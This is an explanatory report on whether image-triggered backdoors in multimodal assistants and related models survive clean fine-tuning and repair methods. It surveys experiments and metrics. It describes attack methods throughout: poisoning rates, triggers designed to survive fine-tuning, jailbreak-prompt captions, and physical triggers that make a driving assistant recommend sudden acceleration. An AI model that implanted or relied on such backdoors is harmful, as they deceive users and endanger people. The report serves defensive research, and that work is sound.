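# Do image-triggered backdoors in multimodal assistants survive later fine-tuning, safety training and new image domains?

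## What an image-triggered backdoor is and how its survival is measured

An image-triggered backdoor is a behaviour trained into an AI model that appears only when the image contains a particular visual pattern or object, called the trigger. The model answers normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance, such as a false description of the picture or help with a request it would otherwise refuse. This report covers such backdoors in multimodal assistants, which take images and text and answer in text.

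Many developers build such a model by taking weights that somebody else produced and training them further for their own purpose. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor that starts from another firm's Kimi K2.5. If the starting weights contain a backdoor, the developer inherits it without knowing. Whether the developer's own training removes it depends on which parts of the model that training changes and on what counts as removal.

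### From image to answer

A multimodal assistant usually has a vision encoder, a projector and a language backbone. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the dimensions of these parts in LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant used in many backdoor experiments. When a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a street and asks "How many cars are there?", the vision encoder (a network called CLIP ViT-L/14) takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 squares, each 14 pixels a side. It produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each square. The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each list into a list of 4,096 numbers, the size that the language backbone uses for a word or piece of a word.

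After that the squares have no special status. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, another open model: the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The backbone processes them together with the question and generates the answer one token at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the first LLaVA, write the path as

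$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, X_{a,<i})$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the vision encoder, $W$ the projector (a single matrix in that first version), $X_q$ the question and $X_a$ the answer, with tokens $x_1$ to $x_L$. (The notation here is slightly simpler than theirs, for a single question.) Any information about a trigger in the image has to pass through $g$ and $W$ before the backbone can respond to it.

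Training does not always update every part of the model. Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's projector, on 595,000 image–caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language backbone together on instructions and answers about images, which is called "visual instruction tuning". The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. Backdoor research still often uses this recipe, but the largest open models are no longer trained this way. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the projector alone first, then the whole model, including the encoder, in three further stages totalling about 2.1 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning followed.

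Developers who adapt a finished model often change much less. *Read Before You Use* (2026) starts from Qwen3-VL, freezes the encoder and projector, and trains only small matrices added to the language backbone, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, found that fine-tuning almost any major part of a model can implant a backdoor. If a backdoor is stored partly in the encoder, training with the encoder frozen leaves that part unchanged. The behaviour can still disappear, but only if the backbone responds differently to the encoder's output.

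### How poisoned examples create a conditional behaviour

A poisoned example is a training example whose image contains the trigger and whose answer is the one the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training set, $\rho = N_t/(N_c+N_t)$, where $N_t$ is the number of poisoned examples and $N_c$ is the number of clean ones. For example, 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones give a rate of about 1%.

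*BackdoorVLM* writes the training objective as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{\Psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[\mathcal{L}_c(f_\Psi(x_c,I_c),\,y_c)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\mathcal{L}_b(f_\Psi(x_b,I_b),\,y_b)\big]$$

Here $f_\Psi$ is the model with weights $\Psi$, $I$ is an image, $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is the answer in the training data. The first part rewards correct answers on the clean examples $D_c$. The second part rewards the attacker's answer on the poisoned examples $D_b$, which contain the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An attacker who can only tamper with data cannot choose $\lambda$, because the victim runs the training. In that case $\lambda$ is 1 and both parts use the same ordinary loss.

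A model that always behaves well, or always misbehaves, does badly on one of the two parts. The trigger reliably separates the examples in one part from those in the other, so to do well on both, the model has to make its answer depend on the trigger.

Nothing in this formula rewards durability, although some attacks add a step for that. Clean fine-tuning, meaning further training on ordinary examples without triggers, amounts to continuing with only the first part of the formula. It includes no triggered images, so it never directly trains the model against the attacker's answer. If the backdoor fades, it does so as a side effect of weight changes made for other purposes. This makes the outcome hard to predict from first principles, so people run experiments.

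### Triggers and target behaviours

The simplest trigger is a small patch. *BackdoorVLM* uses a square of random noise, 30 pixels a side, which can appear anywhere in the image. A blended trigger covers the whole image. In the same benchmark, it is a cartoon laid over the photograph at 20% strength. Other triggers alter the image without adding anything recognisable. A warp bends the image slightly, and a frequency trigger changes its fine regular texture. *FreqDoor* (2026) applies a frequency trigger to LLaVA and two older vision-language models, and requires the trigger to leave the visible content of the image largely intact.

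Attackers optimize some triggers against one particular model, largely because its vision encoder is frozen. *VL-Trojan* (2024) studied OpenFlamingo, an open assistant whose encoder does not change during instruction tuning. With an ordinary trigger, the encoder's output for a poisoned image was very close to its output for the clean one, so the rest of the model had little difference to learn from. *VL-Trojan* therefore used a trigger that moves the encoder's output further. Such a trigger probably depends more heavily on the exact encoder than a cartoon overlay does.

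A trigger can also be a real object. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that a red mug can act as the trigger, and *FlowHijack* (2026) lists a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch. Both papers attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, rather than assistants that answer in text. An object trigger doesn't require editing the image file, but it is more likely to activate the backdoor by accident, since common objects such as red mugs appear in many kitchens.

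As for what the trigger switches on, four target behaviours cover most of the literature on assistants:

- A fixed refusal. The model declines to answer an ordinary question, always in the same words.
- Added text. The answer contains a phrase of the attacker's choosing and, in the attacks that Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes, is otherwise still about the image.
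- A swapped concept. In *CBV* (2026) a girl wading in a lake becomes a dog paddling in it, and the rest of the sentence stays the same.
- Compliance with harmful requests, often called a jailbreak.

Researchers score these behaviours by different rules, which can affect whether a backdoor appears to survive. *BackdoorVLM* counts a refusal only if the wording matches exactly, and judges a jailbreak by whether the answer opens with a stock phrase of agreement or apology. If later training changes the model's conversational style, it may stop opening with the stock phrase of agreement but still supply the harmful content. Scoring only the opening words would then miss the surviving backdoor.

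### Attack success, false activation and retention

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. The false activation rate is the share of inputs *without* the trigger on which it appears. Zhan and colleagues, who study text-only coding agents, give both in the same notation:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta)=a^*]\big], \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

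where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ a clean input, $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger added and $a^*$ the attacker's target. (FTR stands for "false triggering rate", their name for false activation.)

Retention is the attack success rate (ASR) after later training divided by the ASR before it. For example, if a backdoored assistant shows the attacker's behaviour on 95% of triggered images before the developer fine-tunes it and on 76% afterwards, retention is 76/95, or 80%.

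Retention is a ratio, so it doesn't show the starting level. A fall from 20% to 16% also gives 80% retention, though both rates are low. Retention is also meaningless for a backdoor that was never successfully implanted, as happened with several patch triggers in *BackdoorVLM* at a 1% poisoning rate. More seriously, quite different models can have the same retention. The table continues the invented case with three possible results of later training.

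| Invented case | ASR | False activation rate | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 95% | 1% | 80% | – |
| Weaker backdoor | 76% | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Leaking behaviour | 76% | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| Damaged model | 38% | 1% | 35% | 40% |

In the "leaking" model, the attacker's answer has spread to images with no trigger, so the trigger now raises the chance of that answer by only 16 percentage points, down from 94 before training. The model is arguably worse to deploy than before, but it would be wrong to say that 80% of a *trigger-dependent* behaviour survived. In the damaged model, ASR has dropped by more than half, but the ability to answer ordinary questions has fallen by about the same proportion, so the drop in ASR should not be read as a repair.

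Both problems can affect real measurements. Jailbreak scores are especially prone to false activation, because safety-trained models sometimes comply with harmful requests anyway. *BackdoorVLM* reports that an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 complies with 35.6% of harmful requests when no trigger is present. A version with a patch backdoor complies with 32.3% when the patch is present and 26.1% when it is absent, so the patch adds only 6.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the 32.3% score.

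The choice of clean inputs also affects how often a backdoor appears to activate falsely. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a trigger that combines text and image, in which the question mentions a red object but the object in the picture is white. A fair test for false activation therefore has to include questions about red objects that really are red. Testing only on random, unrelated photographs would have made the backdoor look more precise than the evidence supported. The paper includes the fairer test and reports the result as "False Positive ASR".

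A loss of general ability can lower a backdoor's measured success rate even if the backdoor itself has not weakened. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, implanted a backdoor that makes a robot carry out a whole different task when a certain object is in view. With 1% of the training data poisoned, one of their models, tested in simulation, succeeded at the attacker's task 86.4% of the time and at its ordinary tasks 95.2% of the time. The attacker's task also requires the robot to manipulate objects, so a clumsier robot will fail at it more often. Suppose that later training left the link between the object and the attacker's task intact but made the robot lose a tenth of its successes at both kinds of task. Its success rate at the attacker's task would fall to about 78%, a retention of 90%.

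Zhan and colleagues measured both attack success rate (ASR) and general ability. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model's ASR fell from 100% to 20%, while the share of benchmark problems it solved rose from 4.3% to 6.7%, so a general decline in ability cannot explain the fall in ASR. The 20% figure comes from 100 test inputs, which gives a sampling error of about eight points either way. The result also depended on where the trigger appeared. When the researchers placed it at the earliest possible point in the interaction instead of at a random one, the same model's ASR was 2%.

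### Three questions that often run together

Saying that a backdoor survives can mean that it still works after clean fine-tuning, after safety or preference training, or when the images change. Evidence about any one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

In clean fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples unrelated to the attack, such as captions or questions about charts. This training can weaken the attacker's behaviour only indirectly, and whether the behaviour survives depends largely on how far the weights move and in which parts of the model.

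Safety tuning is supervised training on examples of refusing or safely answering harmful requests. Preference training pushes a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, using reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. Both target a general kind of behaviour, so they might affect a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. There is no obvious reason for them to affect one that replaces girls with dogs. The use of reinforcement learning does not by itself determine whether a backdoor survives. In the coding experiment, a second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning, left ASR unchanged at 20%, but it rewarded solving programming tasks, not safety. Retention was therefore 20% across the supervised stage and 100% across the reinforcement stage, a difference that a single before-and-after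 figure would have hidden.

Testing a backdoor on a new image domain involves no further training; only the pictures change, for example from holiday photographs to cartoons or hospital scans. This is a stricter test than using unseen images, which may come from the same domain as the training data. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) tests its backdoor on pictures from two Flickr collections that were absent from the poisoned training data. This rules out memorization of individual images, but the pictures are still everyday photographs with captions. A separate score, the domain generalization score ASR-G, measures how well the backdoor works under domain shift. A low ASR on new images means that the trigger fails to work there, but the backdoor may still work perfectly well on the old ones.

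In practice, these changes often happen together. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a backdoored assistant on X-rays, pastes the trigger onto new X-rays and finds an ASR of 10%. The fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor, or the trigger may never have worked on X-rays. To distinguish these explanations, the hospital could measure the ASR of the backdoored model before fine-tuning on triggered X-rays, and the ASR of the fine-tuned model on triggered photographs of the kind the attacker used.

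## The view that clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

On the optimistic view, clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Clean fine-tuning no longer trains the model to give the attacker's answer, but it keeps changing the weights that produce that answer.

The view also relies on the claim that developers rarely ship a downloaded model unchanged and instead adapt it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. If both claims hold, papers that measure ASR just after implanting a backdoor overstate the danger to the people who eventually use the model. Some results support this view. ASR fell from 100% to 20% on the text-only coding model that Zhan and colleagues tested, and the robot backdoor in *BadVLA* collapses under clean fine-tuning.

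Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) do not accept the claim about developers. They write in *BadToken* that multimodal assistants cost so much to tune that users often deploy open ones directly. They give no figures for this, and practice surely varies. The experiments address the other claim, that fine-tuning removes a backdoor when somebody does it.

### Early evidence from image–text encoders

The early experiments used CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP is not an assistant, but assistants such as LLaVA-1.5 use a CLIP image encoder to process images.

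In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model from scratch on 3 million captioned web images, after pasting a small patch onto 1,500 of them and replacing their captions with ones about a banana. The model classified 99.94% of patched test photographs as bananas.

They then tried the simplest kind of clean fine-tuning, continuing with CLIP's ordinary objective of matching pictures to captions for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. ASR fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. It also stayed at 98% or above for two other triggers, a blended overlay and an image warp. These results count against the view that clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor. Nothing in the clean pairs contradicted the link between patch and banana, and the learning rate was a fiftieth of the original training's starting rate, so the weights may not have moved far.

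CleanCLIP is the name of the repair that Bansal and colleagues proposed. It adds a second term, a self-supervised loss, to the ordinary matching loss, and by default gives the two equal weight. The self-supervised loss trains each encoder on its own kind of data, without reference to the other. For image $j$ in a batch of $N$, it contains the term

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\langle I_j, \tilde{I}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j, \tilde{I}_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

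where $I_j$ is the image's vector, $\tilde{I}_j$ is the vector of a randomly altered copy, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The term is small when an image sits closer to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of other images. Captions get the same treatment. The reasoning is that the backdoor consists of a false link between a patch in the images and a word in the captions, so learning about images without captions should weaken it.

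With both terms, the patch's ASR fell to 10.46%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 19.06% to 18.10%. (These accuracies are low because 3 million images is little data for CLIP.) The self-supervised term alone cut ASR to 0.9% but also cut accuracy to 13.05%, so part of the drop in ASR came from general damage to the model.

The best result for the optimistic view came when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder to classify 50,000 labelled photographs, a normal way to adapt CLIP to a product. ASR fell to zero for three of the four triggers and to 0.17% for the fourth, and accuracy rose to about 40%.

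They also checked whether the encoder itself had changed by measuring the distance between a photograph's vector and the vector of the same photograph with a blended trigger. The distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model, 0.71 after the labelled training and 0.57 after CleanCLIP, compared with 0.4 in a CLIP model trained without poisoned data. So the trigger had lost most, though not all, of its extra effect on the encoder's output.

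The amount of clean data needed to remove the backdoor depends on the trigger. With CleanCLIP, the patch's ASR was 53% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs, 50% after 50,000 and 10% after 100,000. The image warp's ASR fell to 0.16% with only 10,000 pairs. The source of the clean data also mattered, and the better source differed by trigger. Using 100,000 captioned images from one public collection left the patch at 29% and the blended trigger at zero, while the same number from another collection left them at 2.5% and 20%.

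In a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues poisoned the public CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs reduced ASR from 94.6% to 17%, so about one triggered image in six still produced the attacker's answer.

### Attacks designed to last through fine-tuning

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, agreed that specialised defences could easily counter the existing attacks on CLIP, and introduced an attack they described as resistant to fine-tuning. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, extended that attack and tested old and new attacks against the same defences. They further trained the public CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 (0.3%) of them poisoned.

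| Attack | ASR before | After ordinary clean fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP | After CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| Blended overlay | 99.6% | 57.9% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| Image warp (WaNet) | 98.4% | 32.5% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

The older attacks behave roughly as the optimistic view predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the patch attack's success rate by a third and the warp attack's by two thirds. Bansal and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect. The most likely explanation is that their model was trained on poisoned images throughout its original training, whereas here the attacker introduced them after the model was finished. The fine-tuning here was probably also more aggressive, since it lowered an unpoisoned model's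 accuracy by about four points.

The two newer attacks are counterexamples, though the 2024 one, BadCLIP, is less durable than its ordinary fine-tuning result suggests. It kept 94% of its attack success rate through ordinary fine-tuning and 91% through CleanCLIP, but CleanerCLIP, another repair based on fine-tuning, reduced it to 1.6%. BadCLIP++ held up against every fine-tuning defence in the comparison. Because its designers trained it specifically to resist forgetting, it shows what a determined attacker who controls training can do, and its results don't indicate how a typical poisoned dataset behaves.

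Liang and colleagues attribute ordinary forgetting to what they call gradient dilution. At a low poisoning rate, few examples teach the model about the trigger, so clean examples dominate the updates. Further training on clean data pulls the vectors of triggered images back towards those of the clean versions, until the two are gradually no longer separate.

If so, backdoors implanted at higher poisoning rates should survive better. Liang and colleagues tested something close to this by using their backdoor as a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copied model. CleanCLIP reduced the detection rate from 90.3% to 82.3% at a 0.2% poisoning rate, but only from 99.95% to 99.88% at 1%. Bansal and colleagues had found the same tendency with a plain patch. After CleanCLIP, a model poisoned with 75 examples had an ASR of 2.4%, and one poisoned with 1,500 had 7.7%.

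So dilution is probably real, but these differences are only a few percentage points. The attacks in the table vary far more after ordinary fine-tuning, from 32.5% to 99.99%, even though they all used the same poisoning rate. The kind of backdoor seems to matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that a backdoor can persist. It concerns one step of clean fine-tuning:

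$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \;\le\; -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\, g_{\text{ft}}\rangle \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on triggered images, which is low when the backdoor works well, and $\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is its change after one clean fine-tuning step. The gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss are $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\kappa$ bounds the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, the first term on the right is negative, and a small enough clean step cannot weaken the backdoor. This can happen when the model represents triggered images almost exactly as it represents real bananas, because training that keeps the model able to recognise bananas then also keeps the backdoor working.

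Rearranging the inequality shows how much the guarantee depends on the step size. It holds only if

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{2\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\, g_{\text{ft}}\rangle}{\kappa\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}$$

The developer chooses $\eta$ and the number of steps. The proof covers a step that stays in a small region around the poisoned weights. It doesn't rule out a long or aggressive run leaving that region, so it is compatible with the view that clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor if the developer trains hard enough.

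A backdoor can also stop working without any change to the poisoned encoder. Liang and colleagues froze the poisoned encoders and trained a new linear classifier on top of each. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the patch's ASR fell from 97% to 0.19% because the new classifier had learned to use the encoder's output in a way that ignored the patch. Under the same treatment, ASR was still 76% for BadCLIP and 87% for BadCLIP++.

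The patch backdoor no longer works in that classifier, but the poisoned encoder is intact, and the backdoor would return if someone used the encoder for caption matching again. Developers of assistants often freeze the vision encoder too, so their fine-tuning could also lower the ASR while leaving the encoder poisoned.

### Appended text and swapped words in an assistant

The *BadToken* experiments by Yuan and colleagues test this view on an actual assistant, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The trigger, a 30-by-30-pixel logo in the lower right corner of the image, sets off one of two behaviours. In the appended-text version, the model describes the picture correctly, then adds a sentence inviting the reader to visit a website. In the substitution version, it describes the picture but calls any dog a cat, and should answer normally if there is no dog. Before any attempt to remove the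 backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for appended text and 98% for substitution.

The attack changed the vision encoder as well as the rest of the model. When the encoder was frozen during implantation, ASR reached only 48% for appended text and 26% for substitution.

Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on 1,000 clean samples for up to five epochs (passes through the data). The appended sentence disappeared quickly. The substitution backdoor still had a 90% ASR after five epochs, and its false activation rate had risen to 15%. Yuan and colleagues describe the 90% as stable, but fine-tuning ended there, so it is hard to tell a plateau from a slow decline.

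A second experiment varied the number of clean samples and kept training at three epochs. The gap column is the difference between the two substitution rates, in percentage points.

| Clean samples | Substitution: ASR | Substitution: false activation | Gap | Appended text: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1% | 97 | 100% |
| 500 | 98% | 8% | 90 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 15% | 81 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 87% | 30% | 57 | 0% |

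The appended-text column is close to the best case for the optimistic view, since only 500 examples were enough to reduce ASR from 100% to zero.

The caption-quality scores printed beside those zeros are identical to the scores from a different experiment, on the size of the poisoned training set, and were probably copied by mistake. There is therefore no reliable check that the repaired model still wrote good captions, though three epochs of training on 500 image descriptions are unlikely to have ruined it.

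The substitution backdoor looks robust by ASR alone, with 89% retention after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean samples, but the model also began misnaming dogs in pictures without the logo. This false activation rate rose from 1% to 30%. All the test pictures contained dogs, and Yuan and colleagues had checked by hand that none contained a cat.

This is a milder case of the "leaking" model in the previous section's invented table. The trigger still makes a difference, but the gap has shrunk from 97 points to 57. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model has partly forgotten the association between the trigger and the behaviour. More exactly, it has partly forgotten when to say "cat" but has mostly kept the tendency to say it. A developer who counted this as a 41% repair would ship a model that describes dogs worse than the one they downloaded. The fault is now much easier to notice, though, because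 an ordinary test with dog photographs would reveal it.

The substitution model's caption quality rose slightly with more clean data on both scores Yuan and colleagues used, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the change.

Each test set has only 100 images, so a measured 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and a measured zero could reflect a true rate of up to about 3%. The difference between 98% and 96% is within sampling error, but the fall to 87% and the rise in false activation to 30% are too large to be plausibly explained by it. Yuan and colleagues repeated their measurements on up to 1,000 images and got nearly the same rates, but only for the backdoored models before fine-tuning.

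Yuan and colleagues suggest that such similar training had such different effects because substitution ties the trigger to something meaningful, the features of a cat, while the appended sentence has no connection with the picture, and meaningful associations are more stable. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish this from another explanation, that more of the clean examples worked directly against the appended sentence. Every clean description ends without an invitation to visit a website, so every one works against adding the sentence, whereas only descriptions that mention a dog work directly against calling dogs cats.

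### Physical triggers and the cost of removal

If removal depends on the amount of clean training, it matters how expensive that training is. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* that it is prohibitively expensive. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, targets assistants that receive images from a car's camera and answer in text when asked for the safe action. The trigger is an everyday object in the scene: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant. When the object appears, the model recommends sudden braking or acceleration.

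Ni and colleagues implanted the backdoors using road scenes with trigger objects added by image-editing software. On similarly edited test scenes, the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 57.8% for a hydrant to 89.5% for a balloon, both of which triggered acceleration. False activation stayed below 4%. The attack also worked on real photographs of people holding red balloons, where the model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time.

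Ni and colleagues tried to remove the football-triggered backdoor from a LLaVA-1.5 model by training it further on clean scenes from a car's rear camera. They tried 600, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 and 3,000 samples.

| Clean samples | ASR of the football trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% (braking), 65.2% (acceleration) |
| 600 to 2,400 | generally lower with more samples |
| 3,000 | as low as 0% |

This appears to be a success for clean fine-tuning, but Ni and colleagues consider the defence infeasible for driving companies that rely on third-party models. They say it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a benign model.

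The comparison is fair if "fine-tuning a benign model" means adapting a general assistant to road scenes. The attack used 3,000 poisoned scenes and 3,000 clean ones, so 3,000 more is an effort of the same order. Building an assistant takes far more data; the first LLaVA used 595,000 image–caption pairs just to train its projector.

Even on the fair reading, "infeasible" doesn't follow. A company that adapts the model to its own cameras would do this training anyway, so removing the backdoor would cost nothing extra. Only a company that wanted to use the model as delivered would face a new expense, and 3,000 road scenes is a modest one for a firm that operates cars with cameras. The objection is stronger for CLIP. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, call existing defences for such encoders impractical, partly because they need too much clean data, and CleanCLIP did need 100,000 pairs or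 more to deal with a patch trigger.

The football result also has weaknesses. Ni and colleagues tested the repair only on the football backdoor, which was less effective to begin with than the cone or balloon ones. They report only ASR for these runs, not the model's accuracy on ordinary scenes, so some of the fall may have come from general damage to the model. The clean scenes also came from the same driving dataset as the poisoned ones. Fine-tuning on a different task, such as reading parking signs, might have a smaller effect with the same number of examples.

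Knowing when to stop fine-tuning is a more serious difficulty than the cost. Ni and colleagues could watch ASR fall because they knew that the trigger was a football. A developer who downloads a model doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, and so can't tell whether fine-tuning has fully removed a backdoor. Ordinary training can eliminate image-triggered backdoors, sometimes with a few hundred examples. In *BadToken*, 500 clean samples were enough to eliminate the appended sentence, but 2,000 left the word swap at 87% in the same assistant. Clean fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, unless one also knows how much training it had and what kind of behaviour the attacker might have implanted.

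## The view that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning

The case for survival rests on what clean data leaves out. A backdoored model and a benign one can give identical answers to every image without the trigger. If they do, their loss on clean data is also identical:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\Psi_{\text{backdoored}}) = \mathcal{L}_c(\Psi_{\text{benign}})$$

Lowering the clean loss therefore does nothing to favour the benign model. The updates are also small when the model already handles the clean examples well, because each fine-tuning step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the clean loss, which is then close to zero. A competent attacker supplies a model that already performs well on clean examples, so training it further on familiar material barely moves the weights and leaves the backdoor in place.

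On this view, a model forgets a backdoor only if the clean examples conflict with it. The word swap in *BadToken* is consistent with this, because it lasted and few clean examples directly contradicted it.

The argument has a gap, because equal loss means that clean training favors neither removing the backdoor nor keeping it. When the new data differ from what the model has already learned, large gradients change the weights and may remove the backdoor as a side effect. So the backdoor should be more likely to survive the more closely the developer's data resemble the earlier training data.

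### Photographs that unlock harmful answers

*ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest tests on an assistant. The researchers took 9,198 captioned images and replaced the captions of 92 of them (1%) with a jailbreak prompt, text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the full set. The trigger is one of those 92 photographs, with no patch or overlay added.

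The backdoor works in two steps. When asked to describe a trigger photograph, the model outputs the jailbreak prompt as if it were the caption. When the user then asks a harmful question, the prompt is already part of the conversation and the model may comply. Tao and colleagues also tested asking the harmful question without the description step. They tested two jailbreak prompts both ways, one based on role-play and one on a fictional character, for a total of four settings. They used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was harmful.

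They then trained the poisoned models on 10,000 clean samples from LLaVA's instruction data.

| Jailbreak prompt | Harmful question asked | ASR before | ASR after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | After a description | 83.5% | 20.3% | −63.2 |
| Role-play | Directly | 20.3% | 18.9% | −1.4 |
| Fictional character | After a description | 28.1% | 39.6% | +11.5 |
| Fictional character | Directly | 0.4% | 28.4% | +28.0 |

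Tao and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is hard to erase because ASR held steady or rose in three of the four settings, but this conclusion looks weak when the figures are compared with a baseline. The original LLaVA-1.5, with no backdoor, complied with 21.6% of the same kind of harmful questions when asked directly. In the only setting where the backdoor was strong, ASR fell by three quarters, to slightly below that baseline. In the direct role-play setting, ASR was below the baseline both before and after clean fine-tuning.

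The 28-point rise can't count as survival either. An ASR of 0.4% means that the backdoor didn't work in that setting to begin with.

The best evidence for survival in this experiment is the rise in compliance from 28.1% to 39.6%, which ended 18 points above the baseline. But Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improved the model's conversational ability and so made it less likely to refuse. If they are right, the model became more compliant in general, and the rise is weak evidence that the trigger survived. Ordinary training can shift compliance by this much. When they trained LLaVA on the same captioned images without any poison, its compliance fell from 21.6% to 8.8%.

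Tao and colleagues don't report how often the tuned model complies when the user shows it an ordinary photograph, or how often it still outputs the jailbreak prompt when shown a trigger photograph. Both measurements would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

They do report how closely the model's captions for ordinary photographs match the reference captions. For the role-play model, this score (BLEU, which counts shared word sequences) fell from 6.77 to 2.36 after clean tuning, compared with 1.87 for the original LLaVA. Clean tuning had apparently undone most of the change from LLaVA's style of description. Since the backdoor's first step is a learned caption, it may well have faded along with the rest of the captioning style.

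The choice of judge makes the result less certain. Tao and colleagues rescored their main experiments with Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier. Before clean tuning, the role-play backdoor had an ASR of 44.6% with Llama-Guard-3, compared with 83.5% with ChatGPT. The original LLaVA scored 0.9%, compared with 21.6%. They don't report Llama-Guard-3 scores for the models after clean tuning. With a baseline near zero, even a modest ASR after tuning would have suggested that the backdoor survived.

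The role-play backdoor collapsed, as one would expect when a model is trained on something new. The clean samples were instructions and answers, while the poisoned training had used captions. The clean training probably also changed the part of the model that held the backdoor. When Tao and colleagues restricted the poisoned training to four middle layers of the language backbone, ASR after a description was 62.7% and 65.2% for the two prompts, compared with only 8.8% and 22.3% when they restricted it to the projector. LLaVA's usual instruction tuning changes those middle layers.

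### A robot that keeps reaching for the cup

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence, though on a vision-language-action model. Their backdoor, described earlier, makes a robot carry out a different task when a certain object is in view. In the version they tested for durability, the robot ignores its instruction when a cup is in view, and instead picks up the cup and puts it on a plate. Five of the 500 demonstrations were poisoned.

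They fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean demonstrations for 1,000 or 5,000 steps. In separate tests without fine-tuning, they degraded the camera images with JPEG compression at quality 75 or a light blur. Each condition had 500 simulated episodes with the trigger and 500 without. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what the success rate on the attacker's task would have been if it had fallen only in proportion to the success rate on ordinary tasks.

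| Intervention | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's task | Retention | Attacker's task if damage were general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | – | – |
| 1,000 clean steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |
| 5,000 clean steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 85.0% | 81.9% |
| JPEG compression | 92.4% | 75.2% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| Blur | 91.0% | 72.6% | 84.0% | 82.6% |

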